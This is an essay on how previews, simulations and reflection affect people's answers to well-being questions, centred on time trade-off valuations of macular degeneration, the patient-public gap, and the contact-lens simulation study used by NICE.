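# Previews and assisted reflection before people answer questions about well-being

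## What welfare questions ask and why people are prepared for them

A welfare question asks how good or bad a state, a life or a change would be for the person living it. Health economists put such questions to large samples of the public because a health service with a fixed budget needs a way to compare relief from arthritis with restored sight. Policy researchers and AI developers ask them too. Many respondents have never experienced what they are judging, so researchers have tried to prepare them. Some offer a preview, which here means anything that shows a person part of what an option would be like before they judge it. Others offer assisted reflection, which is a structured prompt, discussion or conversation that helps a person think before answering.

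Age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, causes many older people to lose central vision. The middle of the visual field blurs or goes dark while the edges remain. Reading, driving and recognising faces all rely on central vision. If a researcher asks a sighted person how bad it would be to lose it, the person will probably answer "very bad", but a health service needs a number to weigh that loss against the price of a drug.

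### From an answer to a number

The time trade-off is one standard way to measure the value of a health state. The interviewer asks the respondent to imagine living with a condition for a set period, often ten years, and then dying. She then offers a shorter life in full health and changes its length until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with the condition counts as v. If x years in full health match t years with the condition, then x = t × v, so the health state value is v = x/t.

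Some researchers use the respondent's own life expectancy instead of the ten years. *The Burden of Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a patient who expects to live ten more years and would give up three of them for a cure. The patient values seven years of full health the same as ten with the disease, so life with the disease has a value of 0.70.

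On this scale 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. If a respondent puts a condition below 0, the interviewer asks whether they would rather die now or live ten more years, first some in the condition and then x in full health. If the respondent finds these equal, the years in full health cancel out the years in the condition, and the condition's value is −x/(10 − x). Someone who needs four years in full health to make up for six in the condition gives it −0.67, while someone who needs nine and a half to make up for half a year gives it −19, which would outweigh dozens of ordinary answers in an average. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, therefore used a common rescaling that keeps every negative value above −1.

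The formula works only if respondents count each year in the condition equally and are willing to trade years at all, and many are unwilling to trade. In *Patient-reported utilities in bilateral visual impairment from amblyopia and age-related macular degeneration*, patients with macular degeneration in both eyes valued their own state at 0.917 on average, and most of the oldest patients in the study would not give up any time. Refusing to trade gives a value of 1.0, the same as perfect health, however poor the person's sight.

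The time trade-off measures well-being only indirectly. To explain this, Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between decision utility, which is what people's choices and sacrifices reveal, and experienced utility, which is how people feel from moment to moment. The time trade-off measures decision utility even when patients value their own condition, because they still have to imagine ten unchanged years and then death. Their answers depend on how they expect the condition to feel, but also on their attitude to dying and perhaps on whether others depend on them. Evidence from health valuation applies to welfare questions with that limitation.

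### The gap between patients and everyone else

Brown and colleagues brought together time trade-off answers from 82 patients with macular degeneration, 142 members of the public, 62 clinicians from other fields and 46 ophthalmologists who treat the disease. The patients valued their own condition, and everyone else answered as if they had it.

| Vision in the better eye | Patients | Public | Other clinicians | Ophthalmologists |
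|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild loss (20/20 to 20/40) | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Moderate loss (20/50 to 20/100) | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Severe loss (20/200 or worse) | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Patients with severe vision loss would give up 5.3 out of ten remaining years for a cure, while the public would give up 1.4. Health economists multiply such values by years lived to get quality-adjusted life years, which many agencies use to compare treatments. A full cure lasting ten years would therefore count for nearly four times as much using the patients' answers as using the public's. Although the ophthalmologists see these patients all the time, they would give up 2.7 years, which is closer to the public's answer than to the patients'.

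These numbers need some caution because the severe figure for patients comes from 18 people and a grant from the drug company Novartis paid for part of the work. The patients who valued their own macular degeneration at 0.917 are closer to the public in this table than to the other patients.

The patient-public gap is the difference between the value patients give their own condition and the value others give it from a description. Patients more often give the higher value, as they did in *A Systematic Literature Review of Health Utility Values in Breast Cancer*, but with macular degeneration they give the lower one. Researchers dispute how large the gap is on average and whether there is one. *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies, found that patients' values were higher by a fifth of a standard deviation, a small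 difference of about 0.05 on the time trade-off. Another meta-analysis, of 33 articles, reached the conclusion in its title, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*.

An average gap near zero may hide gaps in opposite directions that cancel out. *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* (Powell, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) reports data on how people expect a condition to affect their enjoyment, relationships, independence, dignity and activities, which is close to asking about welfare itself. Compared with patients' own reports, the public overestimated the harm from problems with mobility and self-care and underestimated the harm from anxiety and depression.

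The valuation method also affects how much patients and the public differ. Krabbe and colleagues had 48 cancer patients, 27 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 212 members of the public judge the same 17 described health states in three ways. Patients and the public hardly differed when they ranked the states or placed them all on one rating scale. On the time trade-off they differed a lot, and patients gave higher values to almost every state. Krabbe and colleagues attribute this difference to the method. Age is another possible explanation, because the patients were about twenty years older on average, the analysis did not adjust for age, and a person of 64 may weigh the loss of a few years differently from a person of 44. The experiment also used states described on cards, and Brazier and colleagues note that the gap tends to be much wider when patients value the state they are in.

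### Why the answers differ

The simplest explanation is that the descriptions are so thin that two people can read the same one and value different conditions. Many valuation surveys describe a condition with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that gives a severity level for each of mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In focus groups that Powell and colleagues held with 30 British adults, one participant took "moderately anxious" to mean extremely anxious, while another in the same group took it to mean not very anxious. Several could not picture any condition lasting ten years. Patients also interpret the wording in their own way. Brazier and colleagues cite a patient with a spinal cord injury who answered a question about walking as though it meant moving in a wheelchair.

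Attention is another cause. People who read about a disability focus on it and tend to forget the friendships, meals and radio programmes it doesn't affect. They also tend to think about the moment of loss, so when asked about being blind for ten years, they may instead describe what going blind would be like.

Adaptation is the recovery of well-being, skill or both as a person gets used to a changed condition, while the condition itself stays the same. A cyclist who loses the use of his legs may take up wheelchair sport, get much better at things he could already do, or come to care about other things. According to *Adaptation and illness severity*, people with disabilities report levels of happiness close to those of non-disabled people, while non-disabled people imagine such lives as miserable.

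The best-known error people make in predicting their own feelings is failing to foresee that they will adapt, but they also make the opposite error. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes patients who, at the onset of a disability, expected their quality of life to improve more than they later reported. These patients reported no improvement at all even though they were recovering from surgery, so they may have changed how they used the scale.

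Changed standards are the hardest cause to deal with. After years of illness a person may rate her health against that of other patients, or against what she can now reasonably hope for. Researchers can test for this by asking everyone to rate the same fictional person. In *Assessment of quality of life in cancer patients using anchoring vignettes*, cancer patients gave a fictional person with mainly physical problems a better health rating than the general population did. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues also found, in *It must be awful for them*, that raters' own health relative to the conditions they rated influenced their ratings.

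These causes do not all bias answers in the same direction. Fixating on the loss and overlooking adaptation make the public's values too low. Changed standards raise patients' ratings without any improvement in their lives. None of these explains why patients with macular degeneration gave lower values than the public. An incomplete description might explain it, because the public in that study got only a scenario of mild, moderate or severe visual loss and may not have worked out how it would affect an ordinary day. Depression, which Brown and colleagues say affects 30% of people with the disease, could also have lowered the patients' values. A preview can add detail to a description, draw attention to more than the loss and show how people adapt. It cannot change a patient's standards, so even a perfect preview might not close the gap between patients' values and the public's.

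### Whose answer should count

If patients and the public disagree, an agency has to choose whose values to use. England's agency, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, has asked for values from the general public, while Sweden's has preferred the values of people in the condition. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, searched the literature up to October 2017 and found 82 articles that argue for one side or the other. They grouped the arguments into 16 for using patients' values and 19 for using the public's.

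Advocates of patient values say that healthy people overlook how patients adapt, focus on the wrong things and are too removed from serious illness to judge it. Advocates of public values reply that patients have adapted, recall their past badly and are too removed from full health. Patients do have difficulty judging full health. Someone who has had lung disease for twenty years must imagine full health to answer a time trade-off question, and may find that as hard as a healthy person would find imagining the disease.

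The arguments that have no counterpart on the other side are mostly about authority. One is that taxpayers fund the health service, so their values should guide it. Helgesson and colleagues set this argument aside because it addresses who should decide how to spend the money, not how bad a condition is to live with. That distinction seems right, and it applies well beyond health, since the public may be entitled to choose a policy and still be wrong about what life under it would be like.

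They take more seriously the worry that patients have a stake in the result, since a low value for a condition makes its cure look like a larger gain. They reply that patients usually give higher values than the public, which makes a cure look like a smaller gain. This defence does not cover patients with macular degeneration, who gave lower values, though nothing suggests that they did so strategically.

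The deepest disagreement is about what a health state is. If it is only what the condition feels like to the patient, no outside standard can show the patient's report to be wrong, and the patient is the obvious person to ask. If lost abilities and opportunities count whether or not anyone misses them, outsiders may notice a loss that the patient no longer sees. Some writers compare such a patient to a contented slave. Much then depends on how the person adapted. Few would discount a high value that comes from new skills, but one that comes from denial or giving up hope is more doubtful, and nobody can tell the difference from a single number.

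Helgesson and colleagues favor patients, mainly because patients know more about the condition, but call this suggestion "not conclusive". The review discloses that one of the four researchers had earlier published a set of experience-based values.

### The case for informing people first

Previews offer a way between the two camps by still asking the public but giving them more information first. They rest on the idea that an informed preference deserves more weight than an uninformed one, which philosophers have built into theories of well-being. This idea has been part of the official case for public values from early on. The American panel that recommended using public values in 1996 wanted them to come from "a representative sample of fully informed members of the community". Brazier and colleagues observe, however, that the people asked are usually relatively uninformed.

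The public seems to agree with the criticism. Participants in the focus groups were surprised to learn that health funding is based on guesses about imagined conditions, and one compared this to asking passers-by, instead of the owner, what a Porsche is like to drive. They wanted researchers to inform respondents without influencing them.

That condition is hard to meet. Recordings of a cheerful patient and a despairing one are both informative, and whoever chooses between them has some influence over the answer. Success is also hard to test. Brazier and colleagues discuss a review of 14 studies, none later than 2009, that tried to inform the public before a valuation. People's values often changed, but it was difficult to show that the new values were better informed, except by noting that they were closer to patients' values. That reasoning is circular if patients' values are themselves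 in doubt.

The methods vary in how closely they let a person experience what they will be asked about. Researchers can simulate a condition, present recorded or written accounts from people who have lived with it, or let someone try a change for a time before asking. They can also provide no new information and give people time to reflect, alone or in a group. More recent proposals use AI to help people reflect or to describe how a choice might turn out.

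AI developers face the same difficulty when they ask human raters to judge a language model's replies. The raters score a reply or choose the better of two, and developers train the model partly on these judgments. If a reply advises a stranger to leave a job or move a parent into care, the rater has to judge it before anyone has acted on it. She may know as little about how such a decision turns out as the sighted person knows about macular degeneration, yet her judgment helps train a model that will advise other people.

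## How a preview can change an answer and how to tell the changes apart

People often answer a welfare question differently after a preview. They may have learned something about the condition, come to care more about what it takes away, or only started using the answer scale differently. An agency that wants informed answers should keep changes that come from learning and discount those that come from using the scale differently. It is much less clear how the agency should treat changes in what people care about.

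Belief change is a change in what a person expects an option to be like. Value change is a change in how much she cares about the things she expects. Reporting change is a change in how she uses the answer scale or responds to the researcher, while her beliefs and values stay the same.

### A simple model of an answer

A short formula shows why these changes are hard to separate:

V = 1 − w·b

V is the value a person gives a health state, where 1 is full health. b is the loss she expects, from 0 for no loss to 1 for losing everything the condition could take from her, and w is the weight she gives that loss.

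As an invented example, suppose a researcher asks a sighted woman how good her life would be without central vision. She expects to lose about half of her activities (b = 0.5) and gives the loss a weight of w = 0.8, so her answer is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. She then watches a film about a man with macular degeneration and lowers her answer to 0.4, so w·b has apparently risen from 0.4 to 0.6. She may now expect to lose three quarters of her activities (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6), or she may still expect to lose half of them but care more about the loss (1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6).

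| | Weight w | Expected loss b | Value by the formula | Answer she gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the film | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After, with belief change only | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After, with value change only | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After, with reporting change only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A researcher who has only the two answers, 0.6 and 0.4, cannot tell which of the last three rows is true. Mixtures also fit, such as a weight of 1 and an expected loss of 0.6. The film may also have had an effect even if the answer stays the same. If the woman learns that she would lose three quarters of her activities, but concludes from the man's good spirits that such losses matter less, w could fall to about 0.53 and she would still answer 0.6.

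In the last row, her view of blindness is unchanged, but she gives a lower number, perhaps because she guesses that a researcher who shows a sad film is hoping for one. People can also change how they use the scale. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes a person who rated their chronic pain at 7 out of 10, had a kidney stone, and then rated the chronic pain at 5. The chronic pain had not eased, but the person now knew what worse pain was like.

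Health researchers call a change in what a person's self-rating means a response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* gives the usual definition, which has three parts. Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standard, as with the kidney stone, and counts here as reporting change. Reprioritization is a change in how much different parts of life matter to the person, so it is a value change. Reconceptualization is a change in how the person defines what they are rating, and it does not fit the formula. If the woman first thinks of a good life as a busy one and later as one spent in company, b measures different things before and after the film.

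### Whether people discover their values or create them

Even if a researcher could establish that w had risen from 0.8 to 1.2, they still wouldn't know whether the woman had discovered how much she had always cared about reading and faces, or whether the film had made her care more.

The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024) as the view that people have coherent preferences that their decisions don't always reveal. Biases can sway people in an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentive and experience they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable underlying preferences. If Plott is right, a good preview supplies some of the missing experience, and the answer given afterwards measures the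 same w better.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, sets out the opposing view. When a decision is complex or unfamiliar, people construct their preferences while answering rather than looking them up on a master list, and the result depends on the wording of the question and the form of answer requested. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology and propose a "building code" for researchers. On this view, the woman may have had no definite w before the interview, in which case there would be nothing to compare the later one with.

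The best-known evidence for construction comes from an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave players an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Players first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the riskier one.

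Slovic attributes this preference reversal to the form of the answer. People who set a price answer in money, so they concentrate on the sums they could win, while people who choose give more weight to the odds. In the formula, the way of asking changed w. When experimenters replaced the money with prizes such as a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. In the time trade-off, people answer in years of life, which may draw their attention to length of life in a similar way.

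Supporters of discovery can point to an experiment on the same reversals. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people bid for gambles in an auction and told them the result immediately. Reversals appeared in the first round. After five rounds, most bids agreed with people's choices, and the remaining reversals no longer went mostly in the direction psychologists had predicted. When people set prices individually instead, the first-round results were similar to the auction's, but the fifth-round results were not.

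This looks like discovery, with people learning over five rounds what a gamble is worth to them, but they may only be learning how to bid, which would be a reporting change. *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (Plott and Zeiler, 2010) shows that practice with the procedure can matter a lot. People usually demand more to give up a mug than they would pay to get one. After Plott and Zeiler gave participants paid practice in stating prices, using lotteries, the gap for mugs disappeared. However, the gap did appear in the lottery rounds themselves, and another attempt to repeat the mug result failed.

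Bidders may also shift their valuations towards the prices they see. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) point out in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* that this shaping can look exactly like bidders discovering their own preferences, since valuations move towards the market price in both cases.

Sugden and his co-workers tested Plott's hypothesis and found that departures from standard theory often survived repeated, paid experience. Sugden also reports Daniel Kahneman's objection that Plott treats rational choice as normal and uses psychology only to explain deviations from it. Preview researchers could fall into the same habit by concluding that people have discovered something if the public's values move closer to patients' values, and that the film was biased if they move away.

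The evidence fits a position between the two views. Isoni and colleagues conclude that people do have underlying preferences of some form, but that irrelevant cues can shift them, sometimes with lasting effect. The sighted woman probably does know that she loves reading. She is less likely to have a settled view of how many years of life she would give up to keep it, and she may well create one during the interview. Plott thought that people need repeated experience and feedback to discover their preferences, and she cannot get that with losing her central vision.

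If people build part of an answer on the spot, researchers have to judge how they built it. Slovic writes that "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome." Six tests can help, though each can fail in a different way.

### Measuring beliefs separately

The most direct test is to ask for b as well as V, before and after the preview. The researcher could ask the woman how many hours a day she would still read, whether she could cook alone and how often she would need help to leave the house. If her expected loss rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a change in her beliefs can explain the whole fall in her answer. If it stays at 0.5, the fall must come from a change in her values or her reporting.

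When a preview changes both beliefs and values, even perfect measurements would not give a single correct split between the two effects. Suppose the film raises her expected loss to 0.6 and her stated value is 0.4. Her weight must now be 0.6/0.6 = 1, so both her beliefs and her values have changed. If the researcher puts the new belief into the formula first, the belief accounts for 0.08 of the rise in w·b and the weight for 0.12. If the researcher puts the new weight in first, each accounts for 0.10.

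This test works only if the researcher asks about the beliefs that matter and words the questions factually. "How bad would it be?" doesn't work, because the answer already combines the loss with its weight. Any reporting change also affects the weight calculated from the formula. To detect such a change, the researcher can ask the woman to rate the same fictional person before and after the film, as in the study of cancer patients described earlier. The fictional person should have an unrelated condition, or she may learn something about that person's life from the film too.

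Even when beliefs and values move together, the new belief may not justify the new value. Isoni and colleagues gave 204 students a lottery ticket with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50, and asked them to predict its market price in another group. Half the students picked their prediction from a list of ranges that started at "£20 or more", and the other half from a list that started at £1 to £2. The median predictions were £12.25 and £4.05, respectively. The students then valued their own tickets. The median price they would refuse was £10.05 with the high list and £5.40 with the low list.

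The students already knew the prizes and the odds, so a guess about other people's prices gave them no information about what the ticket was worth to them. A preview can influence an answer in the same way. If the woman learns from the film that most viewers found it devastating, she may correctly update her belief about them and then lower her own answer for no good reason.

### Comparing forecasts with later experience

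The woman may report her beliefs clearly and still be mistaken. The accuracy test compares what people expected with what happened to them. Researchers would show the film to some people at risk of losing their central vision but not to others, record everyone's forecasts, and follow those who go on to lose it. If viewers made more accurate forecasts than those who hadn't seen it, the film improved their beliefs.

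The test would be most useful where people forecast badly. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) cites research in which people predicted their enjoyment fairly well when an experience was familiar and immediate, and a review that found systematic errors in forecasts of happiness. Losing central vision is neither familiar nor immediate for most people an agency asks.

Concrete predictions are fairly easy to check against what happens. A researcher can find out whether someone stopped cooking or how many hours a day she now reads. But people adapt to losing their sight, so a forecast may be right about the first month and wrong about the fifth year. The people who lose their sight may also differ from those whose values an agency wants to use.

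Serious trouble starts when the later evidence is the person's own rating of her life. Suppose the woman answered 0.4 after the film, later lost her central vision, and two years on rates her life at 0.7. She seems to have been too pessimistic. But a rating of 0.7 means only that w·b is now 0.3, and the same ambiguity returns:

- She may have kept her old weight of 0.8 and lost only 0.375, half of what she feared. Then her forecast was wrong.
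- She may have lost exactly the 0.75 she expected and now give it a weight of 0.4. Then her forecast of the loss was right, and 0.4 was an accurate answer by the values she held at the time.
- She may feel just as she expected to feel but compare herself with other patients when she picks a number.

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* notes that a technician can calibrate an instrument against a standard of known accuracy, but people who rate their own lives have no standard except themselves. If living through the change alters that standard, the forecast and the later rating are in different units. *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* concludes that comparing two such ratings is invalid. Researchers could ask the woman to rate her earlier life again by her present standard, but they would then depend on her memory. *Response shifting*,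 a review of interview studies, lists recall bias among the rival explanations and mentions patients who forgot to report changes.

Better statistics can't settle whether the later 0.7 is correct, because that depends on the earlier dispute over whether a lost ability still matters once the person has stopped missing it. The problem is worst for experiences that change what a person cares about. The accuracy test is therefore good evidence about b, but it can't show which w was right.

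### Changing what people see

Researchers can learn whether presentation affects answers, without waiting years, by giving different people different truthful previews. One group might watch a film of a day with macular degeneration while another reads a diary covering the same events. If film viewers answer 0.4 and diary readers 0.6, the presentation has affected at least one group. Standard theories of rational choice require preferences to stay the same under equivalent descriptions and methods of asking.

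Making the previews equivalent is difficult. A film of a man searching a supermarket shelf shows how long the search takes, which a diary may not convey, so viewers and readers may disagree because they have learned different facts. Measuring their beliefs would help show whether this is the reason. Agreement can also mislead, because if both previews cover only the first month after the loss, viewers and readers may agree while both overlook how people adapt.

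Answers that agree under one form of question may also differ under another. Slovic describes a problem in which people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have picked it. Two films might produce the same average on a time trade-off and quite different averages on a rating scale, so researchers should vary the question as well as the preview.

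A related test gives people an equal preview of every option. People answering welfare questions often have to compare options, such as living with poor sight or having regular injections into the eye. If they see a film about poor sight but read only one line about the injections, their preference may reflect the difference between the previews. The researcher can preview both options at similar length, including good days and bad ones, and see whether the ranking changes. Deliberative polls survey a random sample before and after briefing and discussion, and their organisers aim for a similar balance in the briefings.

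Delaney and colleagues show why an untried option is at a disadvantage. They had 646 people play an online game in which they spent a small budget on imaginary fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value to the player, who could only roughly guess it before buying one. Players who guessed too high tended to buy the fruit and correct the mistake. Players who guessed too low often left it alone and never found out, so over time players' beliefs became too pessimistic on average. Delaney and colleagues assigned the values in advance, so the game can show how people fail to discover values that already exist, but not whether real preferences are already there to be discovered.

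Previews of equal length may not be equally informative. A sighted person needs little help to imagine getting an injection but a lot of help to imagine seeing a blurred face. Some options can't have a matching preview because nobody has experienced them yet. Balanced previews are also more useful for ranking options than for valuing each one. If both films are a little too gloomy, their effects may cancel when people compare the options, but each option's value on the scale from 0 to 1 will still be too low.

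### Asking again later

A film may upset people for an hour. If the woman answers 0.4 straight after it and 0.6 a month later, the lower answer may have come from a passing mood, or from the film drawing her attention to reading and faces. It is easy to check whether an answer lasts on retest, but the check relies on the assumption that knowledge lasts and distortion fades.

How long a change lasts doesn't reliably show whether it is well founded. A well-founded belief change may disappear within a month because people forget facts, and a distortion can persist. In the lottery experiment, Isoni and colleagues repeated the market for eight rounds and announced the price after each. In the first round, the median market price was £10 among students who had seen the high list and £6.30 among those who had seen the low one. By the last round, the medians were £5.70 and £4.20, a smaller difference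 but still statistically significant. The effect of a meaningless cue can therefore survive repetition, but the sessions lasted about an hour, so they don't show how long it would last.

Stable answers may also mean that a person has stopped learning. In the fruit game, players changed their minds mostly in the early rounds and then settled, often with some fruits still untried. An observer who saw only the later rounds might have concluded that they knew what they liked. The first interview can also affect the retest. Simon and colleagues (2008) note that people change their preferences as they make decisions. The woman who works out an answer in March may also simply remember it in April.

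The last test is to tell people how the preview worked and ask whether they stand by their answer. The researcher would explain who chose the scenes, what the film leaves out, and how much it usually changes people's answers. The researcher would then show the woman her two answers, 0.6 and 0.4, and ask which one she endorses. There is a case for keeping the earlier answer if she says the film only made her sad, and for using the later one if she says it showed her something she had overlooked.

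Kahneman defended a similar idea in an email exchange that Sugden published. He accepted that choices depend on context, but thought that people often have a view about which context brings out their true self, such as a calm moment with time to reflect. His example was a theatre-goer who has lost either her ticket or its price in cash and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, then changed their minds when they considered the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first stuck with their decision to buy. Kahneman took this to mean that people trusted the answer they gave about the cash, though he described the observation as informal.

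He also knew of cases where the method gives no result. People judge the same public health programmes differently depending on whether they are described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Kahneman had observed that people who saw their own conflicting answers were "dumbfounded" and had no strong sense that either was the true one. The woman might feel the same about 0.6 and 0.4. If so, forcing her to pick would give the researcher a third answer no better than the first two.

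Sugden doubts that people have a true self to consult. He points out that Kahneman's method works only if people's judgments about contexts do not depend on the context in which they make them. A woman who has just watched a moving film may approve of being moved, and a week later may think that the film manipulated her. If the film changed what she cares about, she will judge that change by her new values. Explaining how the film worked can correct a mistake about its contents, but it does not restore her earlier point of view.

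## Simulated impairments and virtual environments

A simulation lets people feel part of a condition that a written description leaves them to imagine. Researchers can blur participants' sight, blindfold them or put them in a wheelchair, then ask how good life would be like that. Researchers in Sheffield tried this twice with sight loss, first using spectacles and then contact lenses. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) used the values from the contact-lens simulation when it decided whether the health service should pay for an eye drug.

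### Spectacles and a person's own health

In *Seeing and doing*, Aballéa and Tsuchiya (2007) had 33 people try on three pairs of plastic spectacles that simulated mild sight loss, severe sight loss and blurred sight after an operation. With each pair on, people spent about a minute walking around an unfamiliar room and looking at books and out of the window. They rated the condition on a health questionnaire while still wearing the spectacles, but could take them off before the time trade-off.

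The questionnaire recorded what people believed after that minute. For the severe pair, 79% said they would be unable to do their usual activities, 42% chose the worst level of anxiety or depression, and 9% (three people) chose "bedridden". Poor sight doesn't confine people to bed, so those three were probably rating how helpless they felt in a strange room.

The spectacles also made it harder for people to follow the interviewer's instruction to ignore any illness of their own and imagine only the poor sight. Some wearers couldn't do it, a problem that researchers who use written descriptions seldom report. Among the first 19 people, those whose own health was 0.1 lower gave the simulated conditions values about 0.06 lower.

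Aballéa and Tsuchiya therefore asked the other 14 people to compare poor sight with their present health instead of full health. In their worked example, a man finds eight years in full health as good as ten in his present health, so his present health has a value of 0.8. He also finds five years in his present health as good as ten in his present health with poor sight, so the combination has a value of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Poor sight therefore lowers the value by 0.4. If the losses from the two conditions add up, as the method assumes, poor sight on its own has a value of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

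The average values for the three pairs were much higher with the second question (0.76, 0.50 and 0.55) than with the first (0.56, 0.30 and 0.29). Chance may explain some of this difference, because the groups were small and the researchers introduced the second question partway through the study. The drug company Eli Lilly paid for the work under an agreement that left the design and reporting to the researchers.

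### Contact lenses with a black dot

Contact lenses imitate macular degeneration better than spectacles because they move with the eye, so the wearer cannot look around a spot on the lens. In *Valuing condition specific health states using simulation contact lenses*, Czoski-Murray, Carlton and colleagues (2009) recruited 108 people, almost all with good sight, and ordered lenses with a black dot in the centre.

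The dots came in three sizes. The smallest was meant to reduce sight to 20/80, which means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 80, and is roughly the limit for reading. The middle size was meant to reduce it to 20/200, which is legal blindness, and the largest to 20/500, the level that untreated patients eventually reach.

An optometrist gave each person eye drops that make the pupil smaller, then put in a pair of lenses. The wearer walked around the room, read a newspaper, a large-print book and the label on a food tin, and watched television. With the lenses still in, the wearer rated how hard these tasks were and answered the time trade-off, then did the same with the other two pairs. Three people couldn't get the lenses in and one left with a headache from the drops, so 104 people tried all three pairs.

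The researchers grouped the answers by how well each person could see with the lenses in, and compared them with answers from 209 patients in an earlier study.

| Sight in the better eye | Lens wearers, time trade-off | Patients, time trade-off | Patients, EQ-5D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/40 or better | 0.706 | 0.757 | 0.746 |
| 20/40 to 20/80 | 0.681 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
| 20/80 to 20/400 | 0.511 | 0.665 | 0.746 |
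| Worse than 20/400 | 0.314 | 0.613 | 0.695 |

Lens wearers and patients agreed fairly well about mild sight loss and disagreed widely about severe loss. Czoski-Murray and colleagues summarised this with a straight line for each group. They measured sight in logMAR units, where 0 is normal and each additional unit means that letters must be ten times larger to be readable:

Lens wearers: V = 0.828 − 0.359 × logMAR

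Patients: V = 0.753 − 0.087 × logMAR

At 0.3 logMAR (20/40), both lines give a value of about 0.72. At 1.4 logMAR (20/500), the lens wearers' line gives 0.33 and the patients' line gives 0.63. Each unit of lost sight lowered the lens wearers' values about four times as much as the patients'. Neither line fits individuals well, since sight accounts for about 17% of the variation in the lens wearers' values and 3% in the patients'.

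In the study by Brown and colleagues, people who had read only a short scenario gave severe loss a much higher value than patients did, whereas the lens wearers gave it a much lower value than patients did. The two studies asked their questions differently, so their results can't be compared directly, but if the goal is agreement with patients, the lenses seem to have lowered values too far. Recordings of patients have raised the public's values.

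### What the lenses added besides sight loss

Before putting in any lenses, the participants valued their own health at 0.960 on average. With lenses in, those who still had nearly normal sight on an eye chart (20/40 or better) gave a value of 0.706, lower by about a quarter of the whole scale.

Some of that fall must have come from side effects of the simulation that patients with macular degeneration don't have. The drops blurred some people's vision, and some found the lenses uncomfortable. The interviewers asked participants to ignore the feel of the lens and any headache, but people may not be able to do that. Czoski-Murray and colleagues excluded the answers people gave without lenses from the analysis. They reasoned that if every pair of lenses caused the same discomfort, the differences between levels of sight would still be right.

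That protects the slope of the line but not its height. Suppose wearing any lens lowered every answer by 0.25. Adding that back would raise the worst group from 0.31 to about 0.56, close to the patients' 0.61, and would put the other three groups well above the patients. The same answers could therefore come from a public that thinks sight loss is worse than patients do, or one that mostly thinks it is milder. Some of the 0.25 may not be an artefact, though, because the lenses may also have dimmed people's sight in ways that an eye chart misses.

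The answers also varied with dot size among people in the same band of visual acuity. Between 20/80 and 20/400, the average value was 0.653 with the smallest dot, 0.486 with the middle one and 0.366 with the largest. This band is wide, so people with larger dots may have had worse acuity than others in it. They may also have been reacting to how dark everything looked.

The order of the lenses mattered nearly as much. Everyone was due to try the same three pairs in random order, but people who began with the most severe pair gave values 0.18 to 0.20 higher on average than people who went from mild to severe. That is about half of the 0.39 difference between the best and worst groups in the table. A person who starts with the mild pair may compare it with normal sight, give up several years of life, and then have to give up even more for the next two pairs. This looks like a reporting change,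 and the answers fail the test of surviving a change in presentation.

Czoski-Murray and colleagues corrected for order by adjusting everyone's values to the level of the people who had gone from mild to severe. That group gave some of the lowest values, so the correction lowered the overall average by about 0.07, according to the study's coefficients. Using another order as the reference would have raised the published values.

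The volunteers were also not typical of the public. The researchers wrote to 2,000 addresses and got 77 replies, but only 42 of those people came. The other 66 volunteers were relatives, friends and colleagues of people who had already taken part. The average age was 32, although macular degeneration mainly affects older people. Age made no measurable difference to the answers, but the oldest participant was 68, so the study could hardly have shown how people in their seventies and eighties would answer. As with the spectacles, people with health problems of their own gave the simulated sight loss lower values, by 0.135 on average.

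Macnamara, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating Macular Degeneration to Investigate Activities of Daily Living*, reviewed 19 simulation studies and rated this study as one of three with a high risk of bias. The study's researchers did not ask the volunteers to value the conditions again a month later, or show them their answers and ask whether they stood by them, so two of the six tests have no result.

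### How NICE used the values

NICE normally wants public values collected with the EQ-5D, which has no question about sight. When patients with macular degeneration fill it in, their score hardly changes between nearly normal sight and very poor sight (last column of the table), so a drug that prevented blindness would seem to do almost no good.

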